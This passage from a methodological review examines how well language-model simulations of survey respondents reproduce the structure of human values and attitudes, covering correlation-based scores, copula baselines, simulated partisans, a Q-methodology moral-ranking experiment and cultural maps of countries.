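| LLaMA 3, with reasoning | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| LLaMA 3, number only | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
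| EuroLLM, with reasoning | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, with reasoning | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| People in the UK | 0.009 | 1.54 | 0.79 |

On individual questions, Mistral with reasoning was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between the six countries in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Libovický calls it a paradox that the settings that best match people's individual answers often match their structure worst.

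The trade-off doesn't hold for every model, though. Across languages and countries, the squared difference and the self-correlation distance correlated at −0.66 for Mistral and −0.37 for LLaMA 3, but at +0.12 for Qwen and +0.28 for EuroLLM. For Qwen and EuroLLM, answers that were closer on average also tended to be slightly closer in structure.

A large distance can mean that a model links the wrong questions, or that it links the right ones too strongly. If the published norms and distances share one scale, the law of cosines separates the two. With norms *a* and *b* and distance *d*, the similarity in pattern is

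(*a*² + *b*² − *d*²) / 2*ab*.

This gives 0.86 for Mistral with reasoning, 0.71 for LLaMA 3 with reasoning and 0.88 for people in the UK. Halving all of Mistral's correlations would reduce its distance to about 0.86, within the human range, but no rescaling of this kind could bring LLaMA 3's distance below 1.18. LLaMA 3 does better on Libovický's distance, but Mistral's pattern seems more human, though exaggerated. Some of that pattern may arise simply because answers to questions on the same topic go together.

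### How much of the distance could be noise?

When correlations come from a small number of conversations, noise raises both the norm and the distance. Libovický doesn't report how many conversations the correlations are based on, or how the norms were scaled. (A matrix of 143 items with ones on its diagonal has a norm of at least √143, or about 12, so the published values must be on some other scale.) Any estimate of the noise's effect therefore needs an assumption.

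Suppose the typical correlation between two of these answers among Americans is 0.14. Mistral's typical correlation is then 0.14 × 2.80/1.66, or 0.24, while unrelated answers from 100 conversations would show chance correlations of about 0.10. Independent noise adds to the squared distance, so it can be subtracted:

| Conversations | Mistral's distance of 1.62 after removing noise |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.77 |
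| 100 | 1.10 |
| 300 | 1.47 |

With 70 conversations, noise alone could explain why Mistral falls outside the human range, but with 300 it could explain very little of the excess. Libovický found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence took several hundred samples to settle, which suggests that the experiments were large enough for most of the excess to be real. But that check covered only the per-item measures, so the self-correlation distance needs a separate check.

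Real correlations across conversations can arise simply because the model sees its earlier answers. A conversation that starts with high numbers may continue with high numbers, whatever the questions are about. This would raise the norm, as a habit of agreeing does in people, without making the simulated respondent more principled.

### Wrong averages can hide wrong correlations

The largest of these comparisons, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, covers 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents. It gave each model 242 survey items in 625 invented situations, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart in Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled.

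The 91.9% share reported earlier implies that differences in averages make up nearly all of this distance. The models' answers also varied little. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less total variance than any national group.

A small covariance term does not show that the correlations are nearly right. The term can never exceed the total variance of the model plus the total variance of the people, so if the scores vary little, it stays small even when every correlation is wrong. Also, people's scores vary from person to person, while the models' vary from situation to situation. The scoring method lets one item count towards several values, which links those values in advance for people and models alike. The study is good evidence that models occupy a narrow and unusual region of human values, but much weaker evidence about whether their values are related to one another as people's are.

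### A rival with no language model in it

A structural score is easier to judge alongside the score a simple statistical program would get. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, made that comparison in August 2026 for 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. The models received 11 facts, such as age, role and sector, about each of 100 of these employees, and filled in the whole questionnaire in one go.

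The main rival was a Gaussian copula, a standard way to generate artificial data:

1. Record how many people chose each option on each item, and how the items correlate.
2. For each artificial respondent, draw one random number per item from a bell curve, with the numbers correlated as the items are.
3. Convert each number into an answer so that every option gets its proper share.

A copula fitted to the same people it is compared with has an unfair advantage, so the fairest version used only the 163 employees whom the models were not imitating. The overall score in the table covers the match in correlations and four other properties, including the distribution of answers and differences between demographic groups.

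| | Match of correlations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.923 | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to 163 other people | 0.805 | 0.824 |
| MiniMax M3 (best model overall) | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (best model on correlations) | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest model overall) | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Each item drawn independently | 0.011 | 0.444 |

The best models only matched a program that has no information about language, work or Lithuania. Still, their match of correlations was far higher than Phi-3's 0.158 on the WVS. These models are much stronger than Phi-3, but the questionnaire is also easier. It consists of scales whose items are meant to measure the same thing, so a model will get much of the correlation matrix right just by identifying which items are similar.

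One could object that the copula was fitted to people's answers and the models weren't. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė respond by giving a copula the same 11 facts about each person, and find that it does no better in cross-validation. This shows that the facts carry little information, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A correlation match of 0.8 from a model is useful to someone who has no survey data and so can't fit a copula, but the model adds little for someone who already has 163 completed questionnaires.

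The audit also found the rigidity that Libovický describes in current models. A standard check compares the correlations between items from two different scales with the correlations within each scale. A ratio close to 1 means that the scales are barely distinguishable, and researchers usually want it below 0.85. In the human data, 33% of the pairs of scales exceeded this limit. In the simulated data, the average was 67%, and only one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the human rate. The models seem to treat "engaged", "open to change" and "hard-working" as nearly the same positive trait.

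Among the employees, favourable attitudes to change were linked to better performance partly through engagement, with a standardised indirect effect of 0.16. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced indirect effects between 0.69 and 1.19. The simulated data also showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. A prediction formula fitted to simulated respondents did worse on real people than guessing the average for everyone (an R² of −0.14, against 0.28 for a formula fitted to people).

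Even when the structural score was high, a simple classifier could tell the models' respondents from real ones almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could not do this for the copula's respondents. The sample is small, has three women for every man, and was collected during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown, and the questions concern work rather than values. These limits applied to the copula too, so they don't explain why the models failed to beat it.

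### Simulated partisans

Politics offers a sharper test because political scientists have long studied how weakly most people's opinions on different issues are related. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that mainly the politically engaged have consistent ideologies, while most citizens decide issue by issue. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tests whether simulated Americans' opinions are as weakly related as real Americans' opinions.

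They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three surveys. The table shows the results for a survey of 622 online workers about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the model's value divided by the human value, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
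| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In Converse's terms, the models simulated a population of ideologues. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three, was the most extreme on every measure. The researchers gave it all the questions for a persona in one call but gave the other two models each question separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Still, it shows that a highly capable model can have this problem to a severe degree.

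Bang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers with similar results. In a study by Yuanming Shi and Andreas Haupt, simulated philosophers' views correlated too strongly across questions, and further training helped only partly. *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, funded by a company of the same name, found that models answered "too consistently".

### Knowing the links and failing to reproduce them

Ignorance of how people's attitudes go together is an unlikely explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) chose attitudes on varied subjects so that GPT-4o couldn't infer the correlations from similar wording. GPT-4o recreated the correlations between pairs of attitudes and predicted people's attitudes from their other attitudes. Bang and colleagues cite a related finding by Nicole Meister and colleagues that models describe the distribution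 of a group's opinions better than they simulate it.

Predicting one attitude from another is easier than simulating a survey in one important respect, because the model is given a real person's answer. In a simulated survey it usually gets only a demographic profile, which leaves out everything that distinguishes one 45-year-old Democrat from another. Even a model that has learned the human correlations perfectly can then go wrong in at least two ways.

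A model that gives its best guess for each answer can make opinions look too strongly correlated. Suppose two opinions each have a correlation of 0.5 with ideology and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a model knows only a person's ideology and answers each question with the average for people of that ideology, both answers rise and fall exactly with ideology, so their correlation is 1. Yet no other guess based on ideology alone would have a smaller expected squared error. A per-item score that rewards accurate guesses about individuals will therefore reward a simulated population whose answers are far too consistent.

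A model can avoid this by sampling from the full range of answers that such people give, but if it answers each question separately, it runs into the second problem. The covariance between two answers X and Y has two sources:

cov(X, Y) = covariance of the persona averages + average covariance within a persona.

When nothing connects one answer to the next, the last term is zero, and all the structure has to come from differences between personas. In a hypothetical example, party explains 10% of the variation in each of three opinions, two about climate and one about veterans' care. In people, the two climate opinions have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.1 with the opinion on veterans' care. If the personas differ only in party, a model with the correct party differences will produce 0.1 for all three pairs. Exaggerating party until it explains 40% of the variation corrects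 the climate pair but also raises the other two pairs to 0.4, four times too high, so no single strength of party effect gets all three correlations right.

When a model answers all the questions in one call, its answers are connected again, though not necessarily in the way people's answers are. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that models reduce a detailed persona to one general direction, such as "conscientious", and that they give the same rating to items with similar wording.

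### When a good correlation comes from noise

To reduce excessive consistency, researchers can make the answers more random by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or writing each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weaken the correlations, but mostly by making each persona unreliable.

The attenuation formula shows how two errors can cancel and look like success. Suppose two simulated opinions have a correlation of 0.30 and the human figure is 0.12. If random answering lowers the reliability of both to 0.4, the observed correlation falls to 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. This matches the human figure exactly, even though the simulated opinions are too strongly correlated and the answers are too random.

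Asking the same question twice shows how often respondents change their answers, which a correlation matrix can't show. When the original survey's researchers asked people again after ten days, they had switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. Qwen's personas switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases with the usual remedies. Someone who used them to study persuasion would therefore find a lot of opinion change that never happened. When Bang and colleagues forced the personas to answer about as consistently as people do, the error in the correlation matrix rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54, compared with a difference of 1.10 between two samples of real people.

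Bang and colleagues then tried adding the stable differences between individuals that the standard personas lacked. They gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and some lasting disagreements with its own party, such as being more conservative than most fellow Democrats on climate. They drew these traits at random, not from anyone's survey answers. With this method, Qwen's error was 1.68, at 95% of human reliability. Giving the personas random hobbies and daily routines instead left the error at 2.10, so the gain didn't come from longer descriptions.

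The method did less well on GPT-6.1 Sol. After the researchers adjusted the answers to match each party's real distributions, the error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for a plain instruction to hold mixed views. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each disagreement uniformly to every question on that issue, so a persona that was more conservative than its party on climate was more conservative by the same amount on every climate question.

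## A forced-ranking experiment: how models and people order 140 moral statements

In an ordinary questionnaire, a respondent can rate every value as important and never reveal which one they would give up. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by making 35 people and 12 models rank the same moral statements by priority. The rankings are some of the most useful data in this field, but the structural scores the researchers calculated from them are hard to interpret.

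### How Q methodology works

The experiment adapts Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935 to study people's points of view. Brown (1993), in *A Primer on Q Methodology*, describes the usual steps:

1. Collect opinions on a topic and choose a set of statements that covers the range of views.
2. Have each person sort the statements into columns, from those they agree with most to those they disagree with most. Each column has a set number of places.
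3. Correlate every two people's sorts.
4. Use factor analysis on these correlations to find groups of people who sorted the statements in similar ways.
5. Combine the sorts in each group into one typical sort, called a factor array.

Ordinary factor analysis groups questions whose answers correlate across people, while Q methodology groups people who rank statements similarly. Researchers use Q methodology to discover which viewpoints exist, not how common they are, so small samples are normal.

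*A scoping review of Q-methodology in healthcare research* (Churruca, Ludlow and colleagues, 2021) found that some researchers chose the method because real decisions also force people to weigh things against each other. Fixed columns also give every sort the same average and spread, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't affect the result.

### The statements and the three human viewpoints

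Zheng and colleagues wrote 140 statements, such as that people should keep agreements even when it is inconvenient, and assigned each to one of Schwartz's 19 refined values. This is a long list, since the median in the 289 studies that Churruca and colleagues reviewed was 42. The nine columns had these sizes:

| Column | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
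| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The instructions described +4 as "extremely important" and −4 as "extremely unacceptable". Most of the statements are hard to object to, so people had to fill the columns meant for wrong or dangerous principles partly with statements they presumably agreed with. A low placement is therefore better evidence of low priority than of rejection.

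The 35 participants came through the researchers' personal networks. They lived in 22 countries, and 31 were under 35. Factor analysis produced three viewpoints. The table paraphrases some statements from the top and bottom columns of each.

| Published name | People | Top column | Bottom column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 | Respect includes the right to say no; people should be free to leave a group | A society that tolerates hunger is failing; a just society protects civil liberties |
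| Civic Decency | 8 | Unpopular minorities deserve equal rights; people should choose their own partners and beliefs | Seeking high status is valuable; generosity should be repaid |
| Liberty & Accountability | 5 | The vulnerable should not suffer alone; failing to comfort a distressed friend is a serious failure | Governments should not tightly control information; those who benefit from unjust systems are accountable |

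The viewpoints' names may have been mixed up. The viewpoint named after liberty and accountability has statements about both in its bottom column and statements about care at the top. "Empathic Protection" would suit it better, and "Liberty & Accountability" would suit the second viewpoint. This doesn't affect the scores, which depend only on the placements.

The published factor arrays for the first and second viewpoints correlate at 0.10, those for the first and third at 0.35, and those for the second and third at −0.02. Individual people may agree more than this, because the analysis looks for distinct viewpoints.

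Zheng and colleagues tested the three viewpoints by leaving out one person at a time and repeating the analysis. The viewpoints' average correlations with the original arrays were 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950. This is a mild test, because 34 of the 35 people stay the same each time. Comparing two random halves of the sample would be a much harder test, especially for a viewpoint that rests on five people. The paper also doesn't report how much of the variation in people's sorts the three viewpoints explain, which is an item on Churruca and colleagues' checklist for reporting such studies.

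### What the models did

The models came from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model ranked all 140 statements from highest to lowest priority. The researchers then placed the first eight statements in the +4 column, the next twelve in +3, and so on. Each model produced ten rankings at temperature 0 and ten at 0.7, for a total of 240 sorts across all models.

The human map places each statement by its positions in the three factor arrays. The model's map comes from principal component analysis of its ten sorts and places each statement by how strongly it contributes to the three main ways the sorts differ. The researchers compared the maps by Procrustes similarity and by RSA, using rank correlation. In the table, "repeatability" is the average correlation between two sorts by the same model. The first figure in each cell is for temperature 0 and the second for 0.7.

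| | Repeatability | Procrustes similarity | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60, 0.77 | 0.37, 0.23 | 0.18, 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.14, 0.20 | −0.04, 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.05, 0.05 | −0.01, 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.07, 0.04 | −0.03, 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.00, 0.93 | –, 0.12 | –, 0.03 |
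| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.28, 0.34 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47, 0.48 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.11, 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00, 1.00 | –, – | –, – |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00, 1.00 | –, – | –, – |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.24, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.02 |

The structural scores are low, and newer models don't consistently score higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has a higher Procrustes similarity than GPT-5.2 at both temperatures.

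Many of the scores could be due to chance. Two unrelated maps of this size have an average Procrustes similarity of about 0.12, and one pair in 20 exceeds 0.17. Nine of the 19 published scores are below 0.17. For RSA, the formula for shuffled scores gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 with 140 statements, so one score in 20 would exceed 0.07 by chance. Six of the 19 do: both scores for DeepSeek-V3, both for GPT-5.1, and one each for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. Those six also exceed 0.17 on Procrustes similarity, so they are probably not due to chance.

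These thresholds are approximate. If one direction contained nearly all the variation in a model's sorts, the average Procrustes similarity of unrelated maps would be about 0.08 instead of 0.12, which may be why some of the Gemini scores are so low. Shuffling the statement labels would give the right threshold for each model, but neither the paper nor its appendices include this permutation test. Such tests are fairly common elsewhere. For example, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) ran 1,000 shuffles to check whether models' answers to items about the same value cluster together more than expected by chance.

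### Why the most repeatable models have no score

If a model gives the same ranking ten times, there is no variation from which to draw a map. Two different rankings give one direction of variation, and three directions require at least four different rankings. Zheng and colleagues therefore leave the score undefined for five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature. They rightly warn against reading an undefined score as either high or low alignment.

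However, the rule has a sharp cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 has a repeatability of 0.997 and gets a score, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at 1.000, doesn't. Both models have clear priorities and almost no variation to analyse.

The perfect repeatability of the two smaller Qwen models at temperature 0.7 is also suspicious. Ranking 140 statements requires about 140 choices. For ten runs to have even a 50% chance of matching, the model would need to assign a probability above 99.9% to a typical choice. That is implausible for a moral ranking but easy for a model that just copies the statement numbers in order. The runs would also match if the provider returned a stored answer. Inspecting the rankings would settle the question.

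Temperature had odd effects on other models too. Six of the twelve were more repeatable at 0.7 than at 0, although a higher temperature should make them less repeatable, so differences between the two columns of scores probably don't mean much.

### Priorities or randomness?

The main problem is that the coordinates of the human map represent people's priorities, while those of a model's map represent only differences between repeated runs of one prompt.

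Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting each statement's average placement across the runs, which removes whatever the model consistently puts first or last. Zheng and colleagues don't mention this step, but one of their checks suggests they took it. They say that three runs are too few to define a three-dimensional map, which is true only after the subtraction, because three runs can then vary along at most two dimensions.

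A model that reproduced the first human viewpoint perfectly, apart from random reshuffling in each run, would have the same priorities as the largest group of participants. But its map would show only the reshuffling, so its expected Procrustes similarity would be around 0.12. A model with priorities that nobody shares could score much higher if its runs varied in the ways people do.

Repeatability is the average correlation between a model's sorts. Because all the sorts have the same spread, it equals the share of the variation in placements that stays the same from run to run. The map, and therefore the Procrustes similarity score, uses only the remaining variation, which is 0.3% of the total for Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 and 53% for GPT-5.1. Across the 19 scored combinations, repeatability has a rank correlation of −0.71 with Procrustes similarity, so less consistent models generally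 score as more similar to people.

A real tension among human values may explain part of this. A model that reflects this tension by alternating between favouring care and favouring order would deserve a higher score than one whose runs differ only in trivial ways. But the scores can't separate this from less interesting variation, such as that caused by the order in which the statements are listed.

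The published list is roughly grouped by topic, with care at the beginning and the environment near the end. The paper describes a fixed prompt and does not mention shuffling the statements. If a model sometimes ranks the statements carefully and sometimes drifts towards the order of the list, its runs will differ mainly by statement number, which correlates with the three human viewpoints at 0.24, 0.26 and −0.14. A map based only on statement number would have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.22, higher than 12 of the 19 published scores. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but shuffling the list for each run would have ruled it out.

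### Average priorities tell a different story

Zheng and colleagues also correlated each model's average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints and recorded the highest correlation. Across the 24 combinations, this measure had a median of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332. Its rank correlation was −0.41 with Procrustes similarity and 0.19 with the RSA score. The researchers conclude that value structure can't be reduced to average priorities.

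That conclusion may be true of values, but these figures are weak evidence for it. If the maps leave out average priorities, we should expect a weak relation. The figures are also uncertain because only 19 combinations have structural scores. Even if these were independent, the standard error would be about 0.24. Most models appear twice, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Brown suggests treating a correlation between two sorts as significant if it is at least 2 to 2.5 times 1/√N, where N is the number of statements. For 140 statements, the threshold is 0.17 to 0.21. The median model's highest correlation with any of the three viewpoints is below this, so its priorities have no clear connection with any of them. The average rankings are more informative about what the models put first.

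The models' priorities may still be within the human range. The correlations between the human viewpoints are 0.10, 0.35 and −0.02, so the best-matching models are about as close to a human viewpoint as the two most similar viewpoints are to each other. To say more, we would need to know how closely the individual participants agreed, which the paper doesn't report.

### Rewording the prompt

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 paraphrased versions of the prompt, running each version three times. The correlation between its average rankings under different wordings was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

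Randomness between runs can't explain figures this low. Two single rankings from the same prompt correlate at about 0.48. Averaging three runs reduces the noise, so two such averages should correlate at 3 × 0.48/(1 + 2 × 0.48), or about 0.73, if the wording made no difference. GPT-5.1 has the highest Procrustes similarity in the study, but most of its priorities change under a paraphrase. The check covers only one model, but it suggests the structural scores might also change with the wording. The researchers couldn't test this because they considered three runs too few to define a map.

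In another check, they did calculate maps from subsets of three of the ten runs, and the Procrustes scores had a median standard deviation of 0.029. They take this as a sign that the scores are stable and that ten runs are more than enough. But scores between unrelated maps also have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a small spread doesn't show that a model has a stable structure.

The scores are less sensitive to how the researchers code the rankings. When they used the full ranking instead of the nine columns, the models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.855 for Procrustes similarity and 0.846 for RSA.

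### Differences between regions of the circle

Zheng and colleagues repeated the RSA comparison within separate regions of the value circle, because an overall score can hide differences between them. The same model could match people fairly well in some regions and have weak or negative scores in others.

This is a sensible use of structural comparison, but the statements cover the circle unevenly:

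| Region | Statements |
|---|---|
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | 69 |
| Conservation | 20 |
| Self-transcendence | 18 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | 18 |
| Self-enhancement | 8 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | 6 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | 1 |

The researchers left out regions with fewer than eight statements, so their score for openness to change comes entirely from the 69 statements in the first row. Of these, 56 are about universalism and only 13 about self-direction. The list has one statement about hedonism and none about stimulation, so the experiment can't show whether a model's rankings reflect the conflict between security and excitement, which is one of the clearest predictions of Schwartz's theory.

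Scores for small regions are also very noisy. With eight statements, shuffled RSA scores have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a self-enhancement score of 0.3 or −0.3 could easily arise by chance. The score for the 69 statements is much more reliable, with a shuffled standard deviation of about 0.06.

### Better ways to use the rankings

Zheng and colleagues caution that other samples, languages or statements might give a different human map, and that they haven't shown that a structural mismatch predicts harmful behaviour. These caveats are right, but they leave open the more basic question of whether the scores measure the models' priorities at all.

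The simplest solution is to correlate each model's ranking with each of the 35 human rankings, then compare the results with the correlations between people. If two people's rankings typically correlate at 0.3 and a model's ranking also correlates with people's at 0.3, the model's priorities are about as typical as a person's. This method requires no new data and works even when a model gives the same ranking every time. The ranking of a model that reversed human priorities would correlate negatively with people's.

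A second option is to treat each model as one more participant and run a factor analysis on the 35 people and 12 models together. This would show whether the models share the human viewpoints or form one of their own. The models aren't independent, since three come from each family, but the analysis would at least use the same kind of variation for people and models.

Researchers could study a model's understanding of how people differ by having it sort the statements as many different people would. Brown did something similar without a language model. He made ten sorts to represent his own view, those of several colleagues and that of a typical textbook. His own sort correlated at −0.67 with the one he made for a colleague who saw the subject differently. A model that sorted the statements as each of the 35 participants, given their age, country and language, would produce a map more comparable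 with the human one. However, people simulated with persona prompts often have opinions that fit together too neatly.

Comparing models and people using repeated runs would be fair if people repeated the task too. A few participants could each sort the statements ten times, and the researchers could build a map from each person's inconsistencies. If those maps also scored between 0.04 and 0.37, the low scores would reflect the method rather than a difference between models and people.

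## Countries and social groups: do models keep the differences between populations?

Zheng and colleagues' 35 participants lived in 22 countries, too few to compare one country with another. International surveys make it possible to compare whole populations, such as countries, parties or income groups. A model keeps the structure if its simulated populations are in the same order as the real ones and the same distance apart.

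### The cultural map

The best-known picture of value differences between countries is a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) describes its two axes in detail. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The second runs from survival values, which focus on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which focus on tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

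A country's position depends on ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country, and qualities children should learn.

In 2024, Tao and colleagues used this map to show which countries' values five of OpenAI's GPT models most resembled. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, set out the method and repeat it with five open-weight models:

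1. Standardise people's answers to the ten questions, and use principal component analysis to reduce them to two coordinates. Averaging these within country *c* gives its point ν꜀.
2. Ask the model the same questions, describing the respondent in several ways, such as a typical person or a world citizen.
3. Convert the model's answers with the human averages and weights, and average over the descriptions, which gives a point μ.
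4. Calculate the distance to each country, ‖μ − ν꜀‖.

Tao and colleagues found that the GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model that it was a citizen of a country moved it closer to that country on the map in most cases. Eren and colleagues found the same in the open-weight models. They also tried a program that rewrites the instruction and keeps the versions with the lowest average distance. They tested it on countries that it had not used for the rewriting. The table gives average distances to the countries in map units.

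| | No country named | Country named | Best automatic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Models had the most room to move closer to the countries furthest from their default positions. With the rewritten instruction, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.3 units closer to Jordan but only 0.1 closer to the United States.

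### Distances to countries and gaps between them

When the prompt names no country, the model has a single position, and every distance is measured from it. Even a hundred distances contain only two numbers about the model, its coordinates, and the rest describes people. The distances can show that a model's default answers are closer to Sweden's than to Jordan's, but not whether the model has learned how Swedes and Jordanians differ, because it has given no separate answers for them.

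Naming each country in turn produces a map of simulated countries, but the average distance only compares each one with its real counterpart. It does not measure the gaps between countries, as an example with three countries on one axis shows.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average distance | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2 | | +1 | +1 |
| Shifted model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
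| Scrambled model | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | +3 |
| Flat model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The shifted and scrambled models have the same average distance, although the shifted model gets every gap between countries right and the scrambled model reverses the order of A and B. The flat model, which puts all three countries in the same place, has the lowest average distance.

Some algebra separates the two kinds of error. Let e꜀ be the model's position for country *c* minus the human one, and let ē be the average of these errors. Then

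average of ‖e꜀‖² = ‖ē‖² + average of ‖e꜀ − ē‖².

The first term is a shift common to all countries, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The second is zero only if every gap is right. Eren and colleagues' rewriting program rewards a low average distance, so it could succeed largely by cancelling a common shift. Comparing all the gaps would show whether it does more than that. The same comparison works for distances between countries inside a model's network.

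Daryani and colleagues used four models to place 40 countries on a differently scaled version of the map: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5. For each question, the models estimated what share of a country's population would choose each option. When the prompt named no country, the models' average distance from the countries' real positions was 0.49 to 0.62. This is worse than the flat model, because the centre of the map is only 0.40 from the average country. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24.

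Daryani and colleagues also report each model's average error along each axis, which is the shift common to all countries. This shift accounts for at most 9% of the squared error for Gemini, 14% for Claude, 25% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Qwen. So when the prompt names a country, a general Western tilt explains only a minority of the error, and most of the rest distorts the differences between countries.

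Placing countries too close together is not the main distortion. Claude's spread between countries was 65% of the human spread on the traditional–secular axis and 88% on the survival–self-expression axis. Qwen's was 77% on the survival–self-expression axis. The other five spreads did not differ clearly from the human ones.

### How steady is a position on the map?

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether a model's position is stable enough to be worth measuring. They repeated Tao and colleagues' mapping, comparing 12 models with 88 countries, and found the same broad bias. All ten models they could place, including four developed in China, fell in the self-expression half of the map. GPT-4o landed within half a unit of the average position that Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models.

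More precise statements are much less certain. GPT-4o-mini was 3.1 units from GPT-4o, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 units from the 7-billion-parameter version. Both gaps between closely related models are larger than the 2.4-unit shift that a change of tone caused in Mistral 7B, the most sensitive model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 reworded prompts.

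Two models had no position on the map because they refused questions needed to place them. Llama 3.1 8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, never answered the one on national pride. Researchers may also reword questions to avoid refusals. When Nguyen and Ahmad did this by asking about "the role of God", the question became the least reliable of the ten. With the survey's own wording, it was the sixth least reliable.

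The study compares noise with the spread between models, which shows how hard it is to tell two models apart, but the choice of a model's nearest country depends on how closely the countries are spaced. The study also doesn't test the gaps between simulated countries, because its prompts never name a country. If a friendlier tone moved every simulated country by the same amount, the model's position would be unreliable but the gaps between countries would not change.

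### When level and pattern come apart

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares groups within one country. In its survey experiment, 843 Americans rated, from 1 to 4, their support for affordable housing in their state, two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. Eight open-weight models answered as Democrats, Republicans or independents who rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright. The three items, three party groups and three kinds of tenure make 27 cells, each with a human average and a simulated one.

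| | Correlation with the human averages | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.796 | 0.638 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.778 | 0.677 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.747 | 0.384 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.746 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.607 | 0.661 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.423 | 0.530 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.011 | 0.502 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.113 | 0.706 |

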